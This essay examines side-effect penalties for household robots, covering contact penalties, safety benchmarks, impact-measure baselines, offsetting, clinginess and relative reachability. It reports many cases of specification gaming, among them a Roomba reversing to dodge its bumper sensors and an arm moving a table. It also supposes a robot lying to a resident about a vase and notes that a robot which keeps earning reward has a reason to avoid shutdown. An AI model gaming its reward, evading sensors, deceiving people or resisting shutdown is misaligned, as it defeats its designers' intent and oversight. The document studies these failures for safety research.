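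Another of their tests is relevant to the contact penalty, which is zero until the robot touches something. Tayal and Nambi normally used a graded safety score, based on a vision-language model's answers to questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. When they replaced it with a simple record of whether the robot had collided, success fell from 54% to 31% in one setting and from 45% to 25% in another. In the other two settings, it fell by 3 points and rose by 11, although they describe a collapse in three of the four. The robot also committed fewer violations with the simple record in the two settings where success fell most. A graded score probably makes the task easier to learn, but it doesn't always make the robot safer.

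Tayal and Nambi tested only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues ran their trained model on a physical robot and reported that it avoided obstacles while picking things up, but they supported this with videos rather than success rates.

*SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained training but uses a video model to predict the safety costs of the robot's actions. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes reinforcement learning for usually treating safety as a soft goal, and argues for enforcing limits while the robot is running, without retraining it.

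### How often current models still disturb things

Most robot models have no such training, and they often behave unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on existing simulated tasks and checked each run for unsafe behaviour, including moving an object other than the target by more than 5 mm, pressing with more than 200 newtons, and tilting a held object too far. Fifteen models completed over 90% of a set of tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one safety rule. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs did.

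Models that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. Across five models that Fan and colleagues tested on the same kitchen runs, the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%. One would expect this if training rewards only finishing the task. The exact figures depend on where the safety limits are set, and a 5 mm nudge is often harmless.

Some of the tasks resemble the errand with the unlisted cereal box. When the robot had to move an item from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a rule. On three other tasks, even the safest model broke a rule in more than half of its successful runs. Fan and colleagues noted that this doesn't prove the violations were unavoidable. But if they were, a heavy enough penalty would make the robot refuse the task, and the designer would have to change the rules or the task rather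 than the penalty.

Fan and colleagues also tried a training method that doesn't require setting a penalty for each violation. They collected 1,600 runs from one model and formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe successful run from the same starting position. They then trained the model to prefer the safe run. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The gain is modest and comes from one set of tabletop tasks. A useful feature of the method is that both runs in every pair finish the task, so no pair favors stopping early.

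## Ways to keep the penalty low and still do damage

Even with a complete list, a sensible weight and a competent robot, training can produce a movement that breaks things without adding to the penalty. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a reward without doing what its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it learned to flip the block over, which raised the underside without any stacking. The paper attributes such behaviour to how the task was described, since the learning method did its job by finding a high score.

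Errors in the touch sensor can also make the penalty too low. Suppose the sensor misses one touch in ten at random. Every route's average penalty is then 10% too small, and the designer can correct for this by raising λ by about 11%. Now suppose the sensor detects every touch on the robot's right side but none on its left. An untrained robot hits things equally with both sides, so the sensor records half of its touches. But training reinforces behavior that scores well, so the robot gradually shifts its touches to the left side. The recorded penalty falls towards zero while the robot keeps breaking vases, and raising λ only strengthens the incentive to use the left side.

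Victoria Krakovna keeps a public list of reported cases of specification gaming. In *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), she limited it to behaviour that is clearly a hack, so a robot that clips the vase because it steers badly wouldn't qualify.

Training can game several parts of the contact penalty, which at each step is λ × (number of touched objects not on L):

| How the damage escapes the penalty | Part of the formula | Evidence |
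|---|---|---|
| No sensor registers the touch | "touched" | informal report of a real robot |
| A body part that nobody monitors does the touching | "touched" | related case in simulation |
| Another object or a person passes on the push | "touched" | related cases in simulation |
| The robot misuses something it may touch | "not on L" | argued, with a related case in simulation |
| The touch or the damage falls outside the count | "number", at each step | related cases in simulation |
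| A second machine does the touching | whose touches count | only argued |

Only the first of these cases involved a penalty for bumping into things. The simulated cases show that training can find similar gaps, but not how often that would happen in a kitchen.

### A Roomba that drove backwards

The case closest to the contact penalty is also the least documented. A Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because a Roomba has no bumpers on the back. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, gives the tweet as the original source. The account is three sentences long and has no figures, so it is unclear how long the training took or how many things the Roomba hit afterwards.

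The story is easy to believe, though, because the arithmetic favours reversing. Suppose the robot can earn up to 100 points for speed, hits ten things on a fast run in either direction, and hits nothing if it drives slowly:

| Way of driving | Speed reward | Actual hits | Recorded hits | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, forwards | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Slow, forwards | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
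| Fast, backwards | 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

Without a penalty, driving fast in either direction scores 100, so the robot has no reason to turn round. The penalty makes the slow forward run score higher than the fast one, as intended, but it also gives the robot a reason to reverse, which scores higher than both at any positive λ.

A rear bumper is the obvious, cheap fix, but the robot would still miss contact with any part the bumpers don't cover, such as its top as it drives under a low sofa. The designer could instead disable reverse, but removing an ability doesn't always remove the behaviour. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a robot from 2004 that could only turn left, turn right or move forward, and earned reward for staying on a track. Instead of following the track round a curve, it learned to back up along a straight section by alternating left and right turns. In another experiment,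 researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper to stop it from grasping a box, but the search program found that hitting the box in a certain way forced the gripper open.

A ceiling camera could watch the whole robot, but it has blind spots too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned from a person's judgement of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. A robot whose penalty depended on a ceiling camera could similarly learn to keep its body between the camera and the vase. More cameras would help, but many residents would object to having them all over the house.

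A robot can keep a force penalty low by hitting something too hard for the force to be measured correctly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts of programs that improve by copying, random variation and selection. In one account from 1997, the program had to brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. It came to use forces large enough to overflow the simulator's calculation, so the simulator sometimes recorded zero force and gave a perfect score. Physical force sensors more often stop at a maximum reading. If that maximum is 50 newtons, a 500-newton blow incurs the same penalty as a 50-newton one. The designer can end the run with a large penalty whenever the sensor reaches its maximum, though faulty readings will then end some runs too.

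Training in a simulator removes most of these gaps, but the designer still has to decide which parts of the robot to count.

### A robot that walked on its elbows

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated six-legged robot. Its makers wanted it to cope with broken legs, so they prepared a large collection of gaits in advance, from which the damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked. To get variety, they classified each gait by the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground, and had a program search for the fastest gait for every combination of fractions.

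One combination required that none of the six feet ever touch the ground. The team assumed that no gait could do this, but the program found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Zero foot contact was one of many conditions the team asked the program to try, not a penalty that the robot cheated on, as people sometimes tell the story. Lehman and colleagues class the result as a valid solution that exceeded expectations. It supports the narrower claim that a rule about named body parts leaves the other parts unrestricted, and that a search can find uses for them that the designers thought impossible.

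A designer who worries about clumsy grasping might penalise contact by the gripper alone. The robot could then push the vase aside with its elbow. Penalising some body parts less than others creates a weaker version of the same incentive. Under the stair-climbing reward described earlier, a robot could hit the steps 40 times with its calves and receive the same penalty as for one thigh contact.

The combined rule suggested earlier would patch this by allowing only a few pairings, such as wheels on the floor. The rule takes almost no extra effort in simulation, but a physical robot that learns in the home would need sensitive skin even on its cables and the undersides of its joints. The rule also doesn't cover objects that the robot moves without touching them.

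### Moving the table instead of the block

A robot can move the vase by pushing it with the mug, which is why held and pushed objects count as part of the robot's body, as discussed earlier under borderline contacts. But suppose the vase stands on a small rug in the passage that the robot's vision system classifies as floor. The robot is allowed to touch the floor, so it can drag the rug out of its way with the vase on top without penalty, even if the vase falls over.

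A simulated arm has done something similar. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a set of practice tasks for robots, including one in which an arm pushes a block to a target position on a table. That year, a GitHub user named Chopra reported that an arm had learned to move the table instead. *Specification Gaming Examples* brought the report to a wider audience.

The reward helps explain the result. According to OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, the default reward in these tasks is −1 if the object has not yet reached its target and 0 if it has, within some tolerance, so the score doesn't depend on how the block gets there. The target was presumably a fixed point in the simulated room, so sliding the table with the block on it could bring the block to the target.

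The task had no contact penalty, but adding one might not have changed anything, because the arm was working at the table and a designer would probably have put the table on the permitted list. Fixing the table in place would be a reasonable patch in a simulator, but it wouldn't carry over to a real kitchen, where tables can move.

The robot can also act through a person. The contact penalty is zero whether the robot asks the resident to move the vase, which is a good solution, or parks where the resident has to squeeze past the vase and may knock it over. Simulated agents have learned to make others move to their advantage. In a football game on Krakovna's list, a player facing only the goalkeeper learned to kick the ball out of play. The goalkeeper then had to throw it back in, which left the player with a clear shot at goal.

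The fix suggested earlier for the jolted shelf was to measure whether the vase has moved. This would also cover the cases with the rug and the resident, but it would penalize the robot when the cat knocks over the vase on its own.

### Unlimited use of anything on the list

The permitted list for the mug errand includes the table, so the robot could move the whole table, as the simulated arm did. If the reward defines success as the mug being on the table, the robot could drag the table to the shelf and set the mug down there. This would scrape the floor, which is also on the list, and move everything standing on the table. Defining success as the mug being at a fixed spot in the room would rule this out, but a fixed target probably made the arm's solution possible.

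Once an object is on the list, touching it carries no penalty, so training will lead the robot to use it as much as helps to earn the task reward. Whether dragging a table would ever be the quickest way to deliver a mug depends on the table and the robot. The robot may also skid round corners, because contact with the floor isn't penalized, or shove the shelf to bring the mug closer to the edge. Nobody seems to have published a case of this under a contact penalty.

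Limits on force, tilt and speed for each listed object are the natural patch, and they rule out the worst abuses. But a robot can still exploit whatever the limits allow. In pinball, a player may nudge the table, but a hard shove triggers a "tilt", and the player usually loses the ball. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent that could nudge a simulated table any number of times, and learned to do it so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely without causing a tilt.

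The designer could therefore give each listed object an allowance of contact steps. In the earlier example, lifting the cereal box aside took five steps. An allowance of five would stop the robot from pushing the box around the kitchen, but it would leave no steps for a second attempt if the box slipped. It would also still permit one hard swipe at the box. To allow a second careful attempt but not the swipe, the designer has to specify where the box may end up and in what condition.

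### Touches that fall between the counts

As with the cereal box, a penalty at every step favours a short, hard blow over a long, gentle push. The designer could count new touches instead, or count each object once per errand, as in the later calculations. Suppose a chair stands in the way, and the robot can shift it in three ways:

| Way of moving the chair | Count every step | Count every new touch | Count each object once |
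|---|---|---|---|
| One slow push, lasting 40 steps | 40λ | λ | λ |
| Four careful nudges of 5 steps each | 20λ | 4λ | λ |
| One hard shove, lasting 1 step | λ | λ | λ |

The hard shove never incurs a higher penalty than the gentler options, and it is the quickest. Because each object is counted only once, the robot can also hit the vase again without further penalty after brushing against it.

A robot can learn to exploit a count of touches. Stuart Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly* recounts how David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. If new touches were penalized instead, the corresponding behaviour would be to press against an object and never let go. A designer can combine penalties for new touches, time in contact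 and force, but then has three weights to balance.

A robot can miss a brief touch if it happens between sensor checks. Suppose a physical robot checks its touch sensors every tenth of a second. A knock lasting a fiftieth of a second has only a 20% chance of coinciding with a check, so its average penalty is 0.2λ. A gentle push lasting one second coincides with ten checks and incurs a penalty of 10λ, 50 times as much. The designer can prevent missed touches by having the sensor store any touch until the next check.

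Simulators also advance time in steps, and objects can pass into each other between steps. Lehman and colleagues report that simulated soft robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator take longer steps. The robots' lowest cells could then sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator pushed the cells back out, and the robots used that push to travel. In a simulated kitchen, a robot might similarly learn to swing its arm through a vase so fast that the simulator misses the collision, though the same movement would break a real vase. Shorter steps reduce the risk but make training slower.

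If the penalty counts contact only while the motors are running, so that a robot resting against a wall isn't penalised, a robot could cut its motors just before it reached the chair and coast into it. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar failure in GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. GenProg had a limit on how much processor time its programs could use, and it produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping didn't count towards the limit.

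### Damage before and after the count

Designers often leave the start of a run unscored, and Lehman and colleagues give an example where this was necessary. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and selected them for their average speed over the ground. They grew tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly made them fast. To prevent this, he had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

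The elbow-walking robot benefited from the same kind of grace period. It met the condition of zero foot contact only because contact in the first few tenths of a second didn't count, and it presumably turned over during that time. For the kitchen robot, the fix is to count contact from the moment it switches on. If it starts against a wall, it will receive a small penalty that it can't avoid, but this does little harm because every policy receives it.

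Damage that happens after the run ends is harder to prevent. If the errand ends when the mug reaches the table, the robot could leave the cereal box hanging over the edge of the shelf, and the box might fall a minute later, when nothing is being scored. This is the same problem as the running tap, except that training may favour the delay. If the designer adds a penalty for cereal spilled during the errand, the robot scores better when the box falls a minute late than when it falls at once. A simulated pancake-making robot on Krakovna's list learned to throw the pancake as high as it could, to keep it off the ground for longer.

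Watching for longer helps only if the designer checks for damage rather than contact, because the robot isn't touching the box when it falls. It also lengthens training. If the errand takes 40 steps and the designer watches for another 400, each run is 11 times as long. Discounting then removes most of the benefit. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 10 that arrives 400 steps after an action is discounted to 10 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.18. The designer can avoid this by not discounting the penalty for late damage, but damage that appears after the last check still incurs no penalty.

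### Letting another machine do it

Suppose a cardboard box blocks the short passage, and the household also has a robot vacuum. The kitchen robot can press the vacuum's start button and wait while the vacuum pushes the box aside and bumps into the vase. The button is on the permitted list, perhaps because the resident often asks the robot to start the vacuum. The formula counts only the kitchen robot's own touches, so the penalty is zero.

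This gap has been argued for but not demonstrated. A robot that learns by trial and error can find it only if the training kitchen contains a second machine that the robot can start, and if starting that machine helps with an errand. A designer could therefore avoid teaching the robot to exploit the gap by leaving other machines out of the simulator, but then the robot would get no practice at operating appliances, which is part of what people want a household robot for.

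The direct fix is to penalize the robot for touches by any machine it starts. But robot vacuums routinely bump into furniture. If the vacuum makes 30 such bumps in a run and λ is 10, the kitchen robot incurs a penalty of 300 for starting it, and won't start it even when the resident asks. Giving the vacuum its own permitted list would solve that problem, but if the list permits bumps against furniture, the vase needs some other protection. The robot might also set a timer that starts the vacuum tomorrow, or open a door so that the vacuum's scheduled run takes it into the passage. To cover all these cases, a rule would have to penalize the robot for whatever follows from its actions.

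### When the patches stop measuring contact

Several of these patches leave the design as a penalty on contact. Rear bumpers, whole-body skin, stored sensor readings and a rule about held objects all make the count of touches more complete. They cost money or use computing time, but the designer still doesn't have to define damage.

The patches for the rug, the misused table, the falling box and the vacuum are different because they measure where things ended up and in what condition. With these patches, λ multiplies changes to the room, and contact becomes one of several signs that a change is likely. The contact penalty was meant to spare the designer from defining "change", but these patches require a definition after all.

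Penalties on outcomes also have gaps. Lehman and colleagues describe a researcher who evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first measured the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some creatures became tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how high the block that started closest to the ground rose. Some creatures then evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved their scores nearly tenfold without any jumping.

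Rewarding the robot for each object it puts back could also lead it to knock things over so that it can tidy them up. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes a similar failure, in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalized for riding away from it, so it rode in tiny circles near the start. Ni and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by making the penalty for moving an object equal to the reward for returning it.

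A check on the final state of the room also has to account for missing objects. GenProg once had to repair a sorting program, and the test was whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. Similarly, if the kitchen check covers only visible objects, keys that the robot has knocked behind the fridge don't count as out of place. The designer could require every object present at the start of the errand to be there at the end, but then the robot would lose points whenever the resident took the keys to work.

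## Whose changes count: comparing the room with how it would have been

Counting changes in the room would cover the overflowing sink and the cereal box that falls a minute late, which a count of touches misses. But a change is a difference between two states, so the designer has to choose what to compare the room with. The reward then takes this form:

> reward = task reward − λ × (difference between the room now and the baseline)

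The baseline is the state of the room that the designer uses for comparison. If it is the room at the start of the errand, the robot loses points when the resident takes the keys to work, even though the robot had nothing to do with it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, define a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. Measuring that difference requires a camera to record the actual room and a prediction of how the room would have been if the robot had stayed still, since that can't be observed.

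Krakovna and colleagues describe the baseline as what happens by default, which need not be a good outcome. Comparing the room with this baseline filters out changes the robot did not cause. If a pot would have boiled over without the robot, the boiled-over pot belongs in the baseline.

### Three rooms to compare with

Researchers have mostly discussed three baselines:

- The starting room is the room as it stood when the errand began.
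- The never-acted room is the room as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since the errand began.
- The latest-action room is the room as it would be now if the robot had done everything it did except its latest action.

Ni and colleagues' penalty for moving objects uses the starting room as its baseline. The never-acted room goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, who in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) compared the world with one in which the AI was never successfully turned on. Later researchers usually compare with a room where the robot is present but does nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that these two baselines can differ, because a robot can affect its surroundings just by being there. A motionless robot, for example, still blocks the short passage. Turner and two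 colleagues introduced the latest-action room, and comparisons of this kind are still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a method that compares each action with one fixed baseline action.

Three invented events show how the baselines differ. The table gives the steps at which each event adds to the penalty:

| Event | Starting room | Never-acted room | Latest-action room |
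|---|---|---|---|
| The robot slides a chair aside at step 5 | every step from 5 | every step from 5 | step 5 only |
| The resident eats an apple at step 12 | every step from 12 | never | never |
| The robot catches a falling glass at step 20 and puts it back | never, once it is back | every step from 20 | step 20 only, if the robot predicts the fall |

### The resident's apple

If the baseline is the starting room, the apple the resident eats counts as a change for the rest of the errand. If λ is 0.1 per step and 30 steps remain, the robot loses 3 points. It can avoid most of that loss by taking the apple from the resident's hand and putting it back in the bowl.

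This is interference, and Krakovna and colleagues gave a precise test for it: with the task reward removed, does doing nothing get the highest score? If another policy scores higher, the penalty itself gives the robot a reason to act. When the baseline is the starting room, doing nothing scores −3 here, so the robot does better by taking back the apple. When the baseline is the room as it would have been if the robot had never acted, doing nothing matches it exactly, so the penalty is zero and no policy can score higher.

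That argument assumes there are no chance events. If the cat goes left in the prediction but right in the kitchen, the robot can lose points even if it never moves. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their own method avoids interference, but only in environments without chance events.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tested for interference in a small grid world modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt, so even a tiny penalty can decide which route it learns.

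The researchers combined each baseline with several measures of difference, most of them based on which situations or goals the agent could still reach. Each agent trained for 10,000 runs. For each combination, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that produced the best behaviour. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and interference as 0, and averaged the scores over 20 repetitions.

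An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting room as the baseline, the agent scored 0 under two of the three kinds of measure, because it took away the person's sushi even at the most favourable weight. The third kind measured only how easily the agent could return to the starting state. Under this measure the agent avoided interference, but only because it could never return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not influence its choices. With the other two baselines, every measure came close to a perfect score.

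### A glass rescued and then broken

Suppose a glass is rolling off the table and the robot earns 10 points for catching it. If the robot had never acted, the glass would be in pieces on the floor. Saving it therefore counts as a change to the room, and the robot loses points at every step the glass stays whole. With λ at 0.2 per step and 30 steps left, a robot that puts the glass somewhere safe ends up with 10 − 6 = 4 points. If it collects its reward and smashes the glass one step later, it ends up with 9.8.

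The second conveyor-belt test was designed to detect this behaviour, called offsetting. The belt carried a vase that would break at the end of the belt, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. The run lasted 20 steps, so the agent had time to put the vase back. Without a penalty, it almost always left the vase safe and scored 0.98.

When the penalty compared the room with how it would have been had the agent never acted, five of the eight versions led the agent to put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Another version did so some of the time, which the researchers attributed to training that had not settled. The two that worked penalised only changes the agent could not undo, so taking the vase off the belt carried no penalty and the agent had no penalty to offset by putting it back. But such a penalty would also let a kitchen robot leave every chair upside down,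 since it could turn them back over.

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting room | two of three kinds of measure led to interference | no offsetting |
| Never-acted room | no interference | five of eight versions led to offsetting, one did so sometimes |
| Latest-action room | no interference | no offsetting |

The unpenalised agent did well in both conveyor-belt worlds because, as Krakovna explained, she and her colleagues built them to expose bad incentives that a side-effect penalty might introduce. A reader of *Worrying about the Vase* had the same concern about whitelisting, arguing that adding a safeguard to an AI that already behaves well should not make it behave badly.

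These results show that a badly chosen baseline can cause both failures, but not how often either would happen in a kitchen. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, whereas a home robot would have to guess what the resident was about to do with the apple.

### When people want the robot to undo things

The latest-action room passed both tests because the penalty counts each change only once, at the same step as any reward for it. Smashing the glass later would not recover the points the robot lost by catching it. But this also removes the robot's reason to tidy up after itself, and a robot that opens the front door to fetch the groceries should close it again.

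Lindner and colleagues separate good offsetting from bad by whether the robot undoes a means to its goal or the goal itself. The robot should close the door it opened to get the groceries, but it should not break the glass it rescued. None of the three baselines captures this distinction.

Naiff and Goel argue that reversing an old change can do serious harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. Suppose the robot moved the spare key to a new hook in spring, and the resident's daughter has since learned to look for it there. The penalty compares the kitchen with how it would have been if the robot had never acted, so it still counts the key as out of place. Moving the key back in autumn would reduce the penalty, but the daughter would not find it on the new hook and would be locked out.

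To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues proposed still comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had never acted, but rewarding the robot for every state in which its task remains done. If the robot earns 0.5 points for each step that the glass is whole, breaking it saves 0.2 points a step but loses 0.5. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the robot ignore other damage. They also argued that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that a robot that keeps earning after the task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off.

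Lindner and colleagues suggested using a map of causes and effects instead. The robot would leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal, but could undo anything else. This works for the glass and the door, but someone has to supply the map, and they left open how to extend the idea to tasks without a single goal. They concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem.

### Damage the robot set going earlier

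Comparing with the latest-action room has its own flaw, which is that it can miss delayed damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high building. By the time the vase reaches the ground, it would break no matter what the agent did at that last step. The comparison room therefore also contains a broken vase, and the difference is zero.

The usual fix is for the robot to predict two futures after each action, one starting from the room as it is now and one from the room as it would be had it not taken that action. It assumes it does nothing further in either future, then compares them. The vase breaks in the first future but not in the second, so the robot incurs the penalty when it lets go.

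The result depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Turner and two colleagues compared the futures at a single later moment, which misses any damage that happens afterwards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* adds up the differences at all later moments, with less weight on distant ones. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a sink starts to overflow 200 steps after the robot opens the tap, the lasting damage counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of what it would if the overflow started immediately.

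The penalty can fail even when the agent's predictions are perfect, as Krakovna and colleagues illustrated with a door. The agent has to open the door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Because the agent predicts this, it incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

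The resident's tap works the same way. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a glass of water, loses 5 if the sink overflows, and loses 0.1 for the second it takes to turn off the tap. Suppose also that the designer watches long enough to see the sink overflow.

| Baseline | Leave the tap running | Turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Never-acted room | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |
| Latest-action room, looking ahead | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 |

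With the latest-action room, the robot scores slightly higher if it lets the kitchen flood. If the penalty also counts changes for the better, turning off the tap adds an even larger penalty, because it prevents the overflow that the latest-action room now includes. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the never-acted room, even though it tends to cause offsetting. That seems the better choice for household errands, since a robot opens taps and doors every day and rarely has to rescue a glass. However, they demonstrated the door problem with a worked example, not a trained agent.

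### What "doing nothing" means

Two of the baselines depend on what would happen if the robot did nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines doing nothing as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. If the agent were driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spilled any coffee in the car, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling it.

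A gripper that opens when it loses power creates the same problem in the kitchen if doing "nothing" means cutting the power. At every step on the way to the table, the latest-action room contains a falling mug, so the robot can drop the mug without penalty. The designer can fix this by defining "nothing" as standing still and keeping hold of the mug. That definition would not help a robot steadying someone on the stairs, because standing still could pull them over. In the slides *Measuring side effects*, Krakovna lists how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question.

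The prediction also gets worse with time. If the robot had not brought the mug, the resident would have gone to fetch it and might have noticed the biscuits. After an hour, the real kitchen and the imagined one could differ in dozens of ways that don't matter. Lindner and colleagues warned that in surroundings this sensitive to small changes, a penalty on differences discourages nearly every action. Lowering λ enough for the robot to move may then make the penalty too weak to prevent real damage.

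They suggested comparing how likely an outcome is with and without the robot, instead of comparing two particular kitchens. If the vase would break on one day in 1,000 without the robot and on one day in 50 with it, the robot is probably responsible for most of the breakages. Armstrong and Levinstein had already framed the comparison in terms of probabilities, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on the idea.

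### The resident who brushes against the robot

A contact penalty needs none of these predictions because it counts only the robot's own touches. The resident can eat apples and move chairs without adding to the penalty, so the robot has no direct reason to keep other people's belongings in place. For the same reason, the penalty does not count the overflowing sink or other indirect effects of the robot's actions.

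In an empty kitchen, the contact penalty passes Krakovna and colleagues' test for interference, because a robot with no errand gets the best possible score by standing still and touching only the floor. With people around, the penalty can fail the test, because the robot can avoid being brushed against by hiding in the utility room, as noted earlier. If a cat likes to rub against the robot's base, the robot also has a reason to shut the utility room door. If the door is not on the permitted list, pushing it shut adds λ to the penalty once, but every visit from the cat adds at least that much.

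The designer could borrow a baseline and count a touch only if it would not have happened in the comparison room. Suppose the robot would have stayed at its charging dock if it had never acted:

| Incident | Count every touch | Never-acted room | Latest-action room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident backs into the robot at its dock | λ | 0 | 0 |
| The resident backs into the robot, which stopped in the passage a minute ago | λ | λ | 0 |
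| The robot drives into the resident | λ | λ | λ |

Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had never acted comes closest to how most people would assign blame. If the comparison instead leaves out only the robot's latest action, a robot parked in the passage escapes blame, unless the comparison also includes a prediction that the resident will come that way. But the first comparison also has a problem if the resident came into the kitchen only because the robot was slow with the mug.

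### Effects that pass through other people

Turner called an agent clingy if it not only avoids having effects itself but also stops other people from having them, and he acknowledged that his whitelisting agents were clingy. In *Worrying about the Vase*, he traced the problem to responsibility, using the example of a forest fire in California. A person might light the fire, persuade someone else to light it, or incite someone without meaning to. Least directly, a person's trivial act might set off a long chain of accidents that ends with a stranger starting the fire.

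Turner was not sure that these cases differ much, taken literally. In each, the fire happens if the person acts and not otherwise. He suspected that people feel less responsible in the remote cases because they can't foresee the fire. A robot that predicts well could foresee it, so it would have a reason to control more and more of what the people around it do.

Krakovna suggested in the comments that an inaction baseline might solve this. The agent would incur a penalty only for unlisted changes that it caused and that would not have happened by default. It could work out the default by simulating its surroundings or using a causal model. It would then incur no penalty for the resident's apple, which the resident would have eaten anyway.

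Turner replied that people also react to the agent, and the baseline would still count the results of those reactions. Suppose the robot delivers the mug and the resident uses it to make tea with the last of the milk. If the robot had done nothing, the milk would still be in the fridge, so the robot has a reason to keep the resident away from the milk, even though making tea was probably why the resident wanted the mug. Turner argued that people should be free to respond to what the agent does, as well as to do what they would have done without it.

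His own example was an AI that cures the sick. People who would have died go on to live and break things, and all of those changes count against the AI. Its best plan might be to cure them and then put them in some kind of suspended state.

According to the slides in *Measuring side effects*, the penalty should apply only to the agent's own effects, not to those of other agents. But once somebody has reacted to the agent, it is hard to tell which effects are its own. Turner thought that cleverer comparisons might separate the agent's effects from other people's, or that he might have missed some other solution. He gave little weight to the possibility that responsibility is too closely tied to ethics for any compact rule to capture.

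Another approach is to treat restricting people as a side effect. A commenter on Turner's follow-up post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, doubted that anyone could measure this without creating a strong incentive for offsetting. The commenter also considered penalising any departure from the changes that would have happened at each moment without the agent. This would largely hold the world to a single course of events, which is another kind of clinginess.

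Alternatively, the designer could choose not to penalize the robot for anything a person chooses to do. The penalty would then give the robot no reason to interfere when the resident makes tea. But the robot could also get the vase out of its way without penalty by falsely telling the resident that it is cracked and should be thrown away.

A reasonable compromise for a home robot might be to base its responsibility on what the resident knew. The robot would be responsible if the resident tripped over a box it had left in the dark, or threw out a good vase because the robot told them something false. It would not be responsible for the milk, because the resident knew what they were doing. To apply this rule, the robot would have to estimate what the resident knew, which is probably harder than estimating where an object is.

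## Penalising lost options instead of contact

After choosing a baseline, the designer must decide how to measure the difference between the real room and the comparison room. The main alternative to counting touches or adding up distances is to measure what the robot can no longer do. This penalty on lost options would be large for breaking the vase, because the robot can no longer put flowers in it, and small or zero for sliding a chair aside, because the robot can still slide it back. It would not need a permitted list.

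### Situations the robot can no longer reach

The simplest penalty of this kind applies in full whenever the robot can't return the room to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues noted that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would incur the same penalty. A robot that had broken eggs for an omelette would then have no reason to protect anything else.

Relative reachability, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* introduced, replaces the single question of getting back to the baseline with an average over all possible states:

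> penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) is the reachability of s from x, a number between 0 and 1. If the robot needs n steps to get from x to s, R is γⁿ, and if it can never get there, R is 0. With γ at 1, R is 1 for any state the robot can reach. Taking the larger of the difference and zero means the robot earns no credit for states that have become easier to reach.

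Suppose the robot can stand in four positions along the short passage and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes eight states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all eight, because it can break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only the four with a broken vase. With γ at 1, the penalty is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5.

Adding the cereal box, which is either in front of the mug or moved aside, brings the number of states to 16. Moving the box makes none of them unreachable as long as the robot can put it back, so the penalty is zero. Breaking the vase still makes half of them unreachable, so its penalty is still 0.5. A contact penalty would be λ for one touch of either object if neither were on the permitted list.

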